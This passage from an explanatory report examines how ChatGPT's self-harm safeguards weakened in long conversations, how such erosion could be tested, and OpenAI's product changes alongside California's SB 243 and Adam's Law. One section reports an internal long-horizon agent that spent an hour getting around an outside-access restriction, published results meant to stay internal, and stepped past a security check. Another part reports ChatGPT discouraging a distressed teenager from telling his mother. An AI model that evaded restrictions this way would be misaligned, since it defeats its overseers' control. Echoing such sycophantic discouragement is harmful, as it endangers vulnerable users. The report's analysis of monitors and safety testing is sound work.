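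Automated graders are another weak point. The one Moore and colleagues used had moderate agreement with human labels, matching them 77.9% of the time (κ = 0.566). Random grading errors tend to hide real changes in a chatbot's behavior. Errors that depend on conversation length can create the appearance of change, for example if a grader marks the last reply in a long, bleak conversation more harshly than it would mark the same words on their own.

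### A test that would isolate length

To find out whether length itself weakens the safeguards, researchers would have to place the same message at different depths of otherwise matched conversations. For a message *m* after *d* earlier turns, the effect of length is:

*E*(*d*) = *P*(unsafe reply to *m* after *d* turns) − *P*(unsafe reply to *m* in a fresh chat)

The first tests should use earlier turns about something harmless, such as geometry homework. If *E*(*d*) rises with *d* in those conversations, length is harmful even without despair or flattery.

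The researchers would then repeat the test with conversations of the same length in which the user is distressed. They would use two versions with identical user messages, one in which all of the model's earlier replies are good and one in which some are bad.

| Earlier conversation | What a higher failure rate than in a fresh chat would suggest |
|---|---|
| Homework | Length alone weakens the safeguards |
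| Distress, with good replies | The user's despair affects the model, if the homework version shows no such rise |
| Distress, with bad replies | The model is continuing its own pattern, if the version with good replies does better |

The test should include both plain and veiled messages. A veiled message may get a safer answer after a distressed conversation because the history makes its meaning clear, so averaging the results for both kinds could hide that answers to plain messages had become less safe. To judge replies to veiled messages without knowing how long the conversation had run, graders would need a short summary of the user's situation, worded the same way every time.

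The test would need far more replies than most of these studies collected. Researchers would need about 430 replies at each conversation length to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%, and about 2,300 to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. The replies should come from many different conversations, since 430 replies to a single transcript would mostly show how the model handles that transcript. Nicholls and colleagues had 12 replies per model at each of their three lengths. With that many, they could detect the large change in GPT-4o but could easily have missed a smaller one.

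Another version of the test could spread the same earlier turns over several chats, once with memory on and once with it off. This would come closest to how Adam used ChatGPT, but outsiders would have to run it through the product itself. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, according to Nicholls and colleagues, so perhaps only the company can still test the version Adam used.

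## What was changed in the product, in training and in law

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, ten months after Adam died. The model had stopped being the default in August 2025, but paying users could still choose it. Retiring a model removes all its weaknesses, whether they came from the erosion of its safeguards, sycophancy or poor training, and GPT-4o's replacements have generally done better on safety tests. In Nicholls and colleagues' study of a role-played delusion, GPT-4o's replies got worse as the conversation history grew, while GPT-5.2 Instant's got better.

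Retiring a model does not change how OpenAI builds and tests the next one, though. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on self-harm than the model before it. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, when ChatGPT no longer offered GPT-4o. If his father's allegations are true, the problem was not limited to GPT-4o.

### Switching to a reasoning model

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would switch some conversations to a reasoning model when it detected acute distress, whichever model the user had chosen. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies, so it can check a request against the rest of the conversation. The switch addresses weak replies from faster models such as GPT-4o.

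The published scores give some support for switching to a reasoning model. On difficult multi-turn requests for self-harm instructions, the reasoning model o3 failed far less often than GPT-4o, although the choice of test cases may have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage. The scores do not measure how often ChatGPT switches models when it should.

A late switch also leaves the old model's replies in the context. If the handover happens at the eightieth turn, the reasoning model reads 79 earlier replies as if it had written them. In Anthropic's prefilling test, which put its models in roughly this position, Claude Opus 4.1 replied appropriately only 36% of the time and newer models did much better, so the choice of which model takes over matters a lot.

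### Alerts to parents and other people

Adam's parents did not know that he was suicidal, and ChatGPT did not alert them. OpenAI announced parental controls on 2 September 2025, a week after they sued, and launched them later that month. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, turn off features such as memory, and get a notification when the system detects acute distress, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators.

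An alert helps only if the family has linked the accounts, the system detects the crisis and a parent reads the message in time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 25% of families link accounts, the system detects 90% of crises, and parents read 80% of alerts in time. The chance that an alert helps is then 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 18%. Perfect detection would raise it to only 20%, while linking every account would raise it to 72%. Parents who suspect nothing, like the Raines, have little reason to set up the controls.

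Measures tied to an account also fail if the user opens another one. The committee's analysis describes a case from Tumbler Ridge, Canada, where OpenAI had banned a user over posts about gun violence eight months before she killed eight people. The company discovered her second account only after the attack. A teenager might open a second account for a more ordinary reason, such as wanting privacy from a parent.

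In January 2026, OpenAI began using age prediction, which estimates from account details and patterns of use whether someone is probably under 18. This addresses a gap in the safeguards the company listed in August 2025, which gave minors stronger protections only if OpenAI knew their age. The estimate will sometimes be wrong, giving some teenagers the adult version and some adults the restrictions meant for minors. Adam would have been easy to identify as a minor if, as his parents allege, ChatGPT's memory already contained his age. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI launched a separate ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026.

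Neither measure would have covered Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29. For adults, OpenAI adopted trusted contacts, people a user names in advance whom the company can notify if it detects a serious risk. Because the user consents, this is less intrusive than sending the police, but people who feel like a burden to others may not name anyone. Whether these alerts save lives is still unknown, and finding out will be hard because it requires following people after an alert is sent.

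### The update of 14 May 2026

All of these measures depend on detecting danger, and some dangers are not visible in any one message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to detect these dangers, both within a chat and across separate chats.

OpenAI worked with mental health experts to revise its policies and training so that ChatGPT would notice warning signs as they accumulate within a chat and interpret later requests with those signs in mind. It also added what it calls safety summaries, which carry information between chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about something a user disclosed earlier. The system keeps the note for a limited time and gives it to ChatGPT in a later conversation only if the note is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use these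 notes, for example by refusing to provide details or steering the user toward something safer.

If someone discloses a suicide attempt on Monday and opens a new chat on Thursday with a question that looks innocent by itself, the model receives only the question unless a note about the disclosure carries over. ChatGPT's ordinary memory might carry it over, but that memory exists to personalize replies and could just as easily bring back the intimate tone of Monday's chat. A safety summary should give the model the information about risk without restoring that tone.

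It makes sense to carry over a user's history of self-harm and suicide attempts between conversations. Saltz and Leibowicz write that these are the strongest predictors of suicide, and that most AI systems have no access to this history.

OpenAI reports that in long single conversations, the rate of intended safe replies rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, the rates for GPT-5.5 Instant rose by 39% and 52% respectively. The company gave no starting rates, but because no rate can exceed 100%, a relative gain of 50% is possible only if the model had previously given the intended reply at most two-thirds of the time.

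| Safe replies before | Safe replies after a 50% gain | Replies that still fall short |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 60% | 90% | 10% |

If OpenAI meant percentage points, the starting rate was lower, at most 50%. Either way, a year after Adam's death, the model fell short in at least a third of these test cases before the update. The cases were deliberately difficult, so this rate doesn't measure how often ChatGPT failed ordinary users. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5 Instant scored no more than 72% before the update when the warning signs were spread over several chats, although it scored 91.3% with simulated users in the same month's system card. A good score in one kind of multi-turn test is evidently weak evidence of a good score in another.

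Graders gave the summaries an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, over more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy average doesn't show how serious the errors were. If the scale starts at 1, it could mean that two-thirds of the summaries had a trivial flaw and scored 4, or that about one in six was badly wrong and scored 1. A summary that wrongly describes a novelist as suicidal would make ChatGPT needlessly cautious in later chats, but one that wrongly records a crisis as over could be worse than having no summary.

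The update would probably have most improved ChatGPT's responses to Adam's veiled messages and to the photograph he sent on his last night. It would have helped less on 27 March, when ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother hours after warning him of the danger. More information would not have fixed that reply unless the accompanying training also changed how the model used it.

The time limit on notes also matters because Adam's disclosures ran from December to April. A December note that lasted 30 days would have expired before February. OpenAI consulted clinicians on how long the model should consider earlier context, but did not publish the period. A longer period would protect more people but also keep sensitive notes about them for longer.

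### Training on whole conversations

If the effect of safety training weakens in long conversations because the training consists mostly of short exchanges, the obvious remedy is to train on long ones. The developer would have the model hold entire conversations with real or simulated users, grade the conversations, and adjust the model toward the behavior that earned good grades. This is harder than it sounds for several reasons.

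One difficulty in training on long conversations is delayed reward. Suppose a grader gives a single mark at the end of a conversation, and each of the model's *T* replies independently raised or lowered that mark by the same amount. To learn the effect of one reply, the developer has to average out the effects of the others, so the number of conversations needed grows roughly in proportion to *T*. Each conversation also contains *T* replies, so the total number of replies the model has to write grows roughly with *T*². Going from 10-turn to 100-turn chats would take about 100 times as many replies. Developers have better methods than this, but the difficulty remains.

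Grading every reply avoids the delay, and OpenAI already does this in its 2026 tests with simulated users. But a grader who marks each reply by itself will miss harm that exists only in the sequence. Inviting a lonely teenager to come back tomorrow is kind, for example, but becomes worrying by the fiftieth time.

It is also unclear what the grade should measure. The goal is for the user to stay alive and get help, but the developer almost never observes whether that happens. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Developers cannot train on outcomes that are so rare and so hard to trace to a conversation. They have to grade the replies instead and hope that clinicians are right about what helps.

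The conversations most useful for training and testing safeguards are among the most private things people write. Anthropic tested its models on chats that users had shared through a feedback button, but those users may differ from people who would never share such a chat. Simulated users avoid the privacy problem, but a model trained on them may handle simulated despair better than real despair. Two questions were still open at the Partnership on AI workshop for which Saltz and Leibowicz prepared their primer in March 2026: how to build safeguards for long conversations, and how to measure them without invading users' privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz write that legal and competitive worries keep the companies from sharing much of what they learn.

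Safety training can also cause over-refusal. A model that is penalized for unsafe replies but not for unhelpful ones will learn to refuse, and if all its long training conversations are bleak, it may learn to associate length with danger. The training therefore needs long, harmless conversations as well. OpenAI tested whether safety summaries made everyday chats worse and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences. That result is reassuring for everyday uses such as homework, but it doesn't cover people who are sad but in no danger, who would lose the most if ChatGPT became guarded with them.

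### What long-running agents revealed

Better evidence that models need separate training and tests for long sessions came from a different use of AI. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that can work on a problem for hours or days without supervision. When OpenAI's staff used the model, it behaved in ways that the company's existing safety tests had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access.

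Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a way around a restriction on outside access, then published results it should have posted only inside the company. In another, it got around a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable in isolation.

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. When it trained the model to remember them, the model stayed within its limits for longer. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, though OpenAI gave no rates, and it judged those they missed to be of low severity.

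The parallel with Adam's chats is limited, but in both cases OpenAI had tested behavior over a shorter span than people would use, and checks on single items missed what was visible in the whole sequence. The forgotten instructions are particularly relevant because they suggest that OpenAI's own models lose track of instructions in practice and that longer training can reduce the problem.

However, the agent failed by persisting with a task, whereas ChatGPT failed by going along with Adam. In a chat, the user sends a new message at every turn, and if Lu and colleagues are right, that message largely determines the next reply. An agent may run for hours with nobody steering it. Training an agent to stop at a barrier would not teach a chatbot to disagree with someone in despair.

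The remedy is also harder to apply to suicidal users. OpenAI's monitor pauses the work and alerts the user, who can review what happened and decide whether to continue. With a suicidal user, that alert would go to the person in danger, so someone else has to be told, such as a parent, a trusted contact or a helpline. And OpenAI could watch a few employees closely before it restored access, but having people monitor the public's private chats that closely would be far more intrusive.

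### The Raines' campaign and SB 243

Adam's parents have pursued legislation alongside their lawsuit. On 27 August 2025, the day after they sued, California state senator Steve Padilla told Adam's story in a letter asking fellow legislators to support SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots (California State Senate, 2025). Matthew Raine testified to the US Senate subcommittee in September. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October.

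The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several interactions, so it probably covers ChatGPT as well as apps sold as companions. Operators must have a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours of continuous use.

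The reminder would have done little for Adam. According to the complaint, he was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day by March, so he would have seen at most one reminder a day, and none if he split those hours into several sessions. OpenAI already had break reminders by August 2025.

SB 243 does not require operators to test whether their protocols work, in either short or long conversations. From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. That number, like OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals to Adam, does not show how often a referral was needed.

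According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the industry group TechNet warned that the bill would stifle innovation, while Common Sense Media and other child safety groups opposed it because they considered its exemptions too friendly to industry. Common Sense Media preferred AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would have kept minors from companion chatbots foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it could amount to a total ban for minors. In a press release titled *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), Bauer-Kahan's office accused OpenAI of lobbying against child safety legislation.

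OpenAI and Common Sense Media then jointly proposed a ballot measure but dropped it after other advocates objected to the company writing its own rules. The measure's framework became the starting point for SB 1119, which Padilla wrote with Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks.

### Adam's Law

California legislators named SB 1119 after Adam. His parents were still calling for guardrails in late August 2026 (CBS News, *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*, 2026). The bill passed on 31 August, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. The Raines called it "a serious and much needed step forward" in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September.

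| | SB 243 | Adam's Law (SB 1119) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July 2027 |
| Who gets a minor's protections | Users the operator knows are minors | Users identified as under 18, or all users |
| Long use by minors | Break reminder every three hours | One hour per session and two hours per day, unless a parent changes this |
| Evidence the operator must produce | Yearly count of crisis referrals | Risk assessment before release, independent audits from 2029 |
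| Tests of long conversations | Not required | Not expressly required |

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for users known to be minors when it takes effect in January, but the rules that replace them don't start until July. Read literally, the two laws do not require break reminders for minors in California during those six months. The crisis protocol for users of all ages stays in force throughout.

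Several provisions address behavior that resembles what went wrong in Adam's chats. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, or discouraging the child from raising safety concerns with an appropriate adult. ChatGPT's replies of 27 March would raise at least two of these issues.

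The strict default settings apply even if no parent has linked an account, which avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's parental controls. Operators also have to determine which users are children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators will mostly rely on an age signal from the user's device or app store, and that under proposed state regulations, a user's own statement of age will not be enough.

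When a chatbot operator determines that a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, California's legislation lets it either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Parents may therefore get fewer alerts than they expect. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, described a stronger requirement, reporting that operators would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

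A stronger duty applies once an operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed based on conversations with the chatbot. The operator must then notify a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Adam told ChatGPT about an attempt on 22 March. Lawyers could dispute whether a company "knows" something that a user has told only its chatbot.

The time limits reduce exposure but do not reliably limit the length of a conversation. At the pace implied by the complaint's figures, an hour would have allowed Adam about 80 turns, and two hours a day would have cut his use in March by nearly half. The June version of the bill capped the time spent on a single conversation, according to the committee's analysis, but the final law caps a "continuous usage session". Users aged 16 or 17 can return to a stored chat, so Adam could have closed one at turn 80 and continued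 it the next day with all 80 still in the context. In the tests by Salmani and Lewis, models' safe replies had already fallen by about half by the sixth turn.

The memory rules in Adam's Law come closest to addressing the erosion of safeguards. By default, a chatbot may not use a child's earlier conversations in later ones. For users aged 16 or 17, an operator can turn on this memory only if it has effective guardrails against the "degradation" of its safety measures, which is close to OpenAI's wording of August 2025. The guardrails can include blocking the recall of high-risk topics or limiting the number of turns. Information needed for a child's safety is exempt, so OpenAI could probably keep using safety summaries.

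An operator would need a test to show that such guardrails are effective, but the law does not specify one. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must summarize the results of any evaluation of each covered harm, describe its methods, and, if it relied only on public benchmarks, justify that choice. These requirements allow an assessment that uses only single-turn tests. The law is more specific about menus and settings, requiring companies to test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

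Under this law, families can sue over actual harm from a violation of the rules on crisis response, default settings or harmful replies. Only public prosecutors can use it against a company that skipped its risk assessment or did a poor one, and they can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

### Industry objections and the final compromise

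The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, though CalChamber (2026) also called it an important step in the right direction. By July, the coalition was objecting that emotional harm to a "reasonable child" was nearly impossible to define, that annual risk assessments and audits were burdensome, and that a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies was too subjective. A group representing startups added that the sycophancy rule might violate the First Amendment.

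TechNet argued that one set of time limits made no sense for both companion apps and a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. The objection is reasonable, because the limits apply equally to time spent on geometry and time spent in despair, and most of what Adam did with ChatGPT in September 2024 was harmless. A parent can relax the limits, but they stay in place for a teenager whose parents never link an account. TechNet also complained, correctly, that there was no evidence yet on whether SB 243 was working, though the law's referral counts would not have provided much evidence.

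Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reported that OpenAI had favored stopping state AI laws a year earlier but helped shape this one, in talks that also involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. In a letter to Newsom on 28 August, OpenAI (2026) said it strongly supported the bill. Forlini writes that Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it does not admit users under 18. Under the final text, however, a company that excludes children must still either check users' ages or give everyone the protections, and must explain publicly how it complies.

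The legislators made several concessions between late June and the end of August. Risk assessments are now due before a release instead of every year. Audits are due every two years instead of every year, and companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032. The legislators also replaced a ban on excessive sycophancy with one on flattery "disproportionate to the context", and removed both punitive damages and a 12-hour deadline for notifying linked parents of a substantial risk.

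The June version would also have given qualified researchers access to anonymized, aggregated data from the audits. The final law drops this and keeps the full reports confidential once they reach the attorney general, so the public will get only a high-level summary of each audit. The first audits of chatbots already on the market are due by 1 January 2029.
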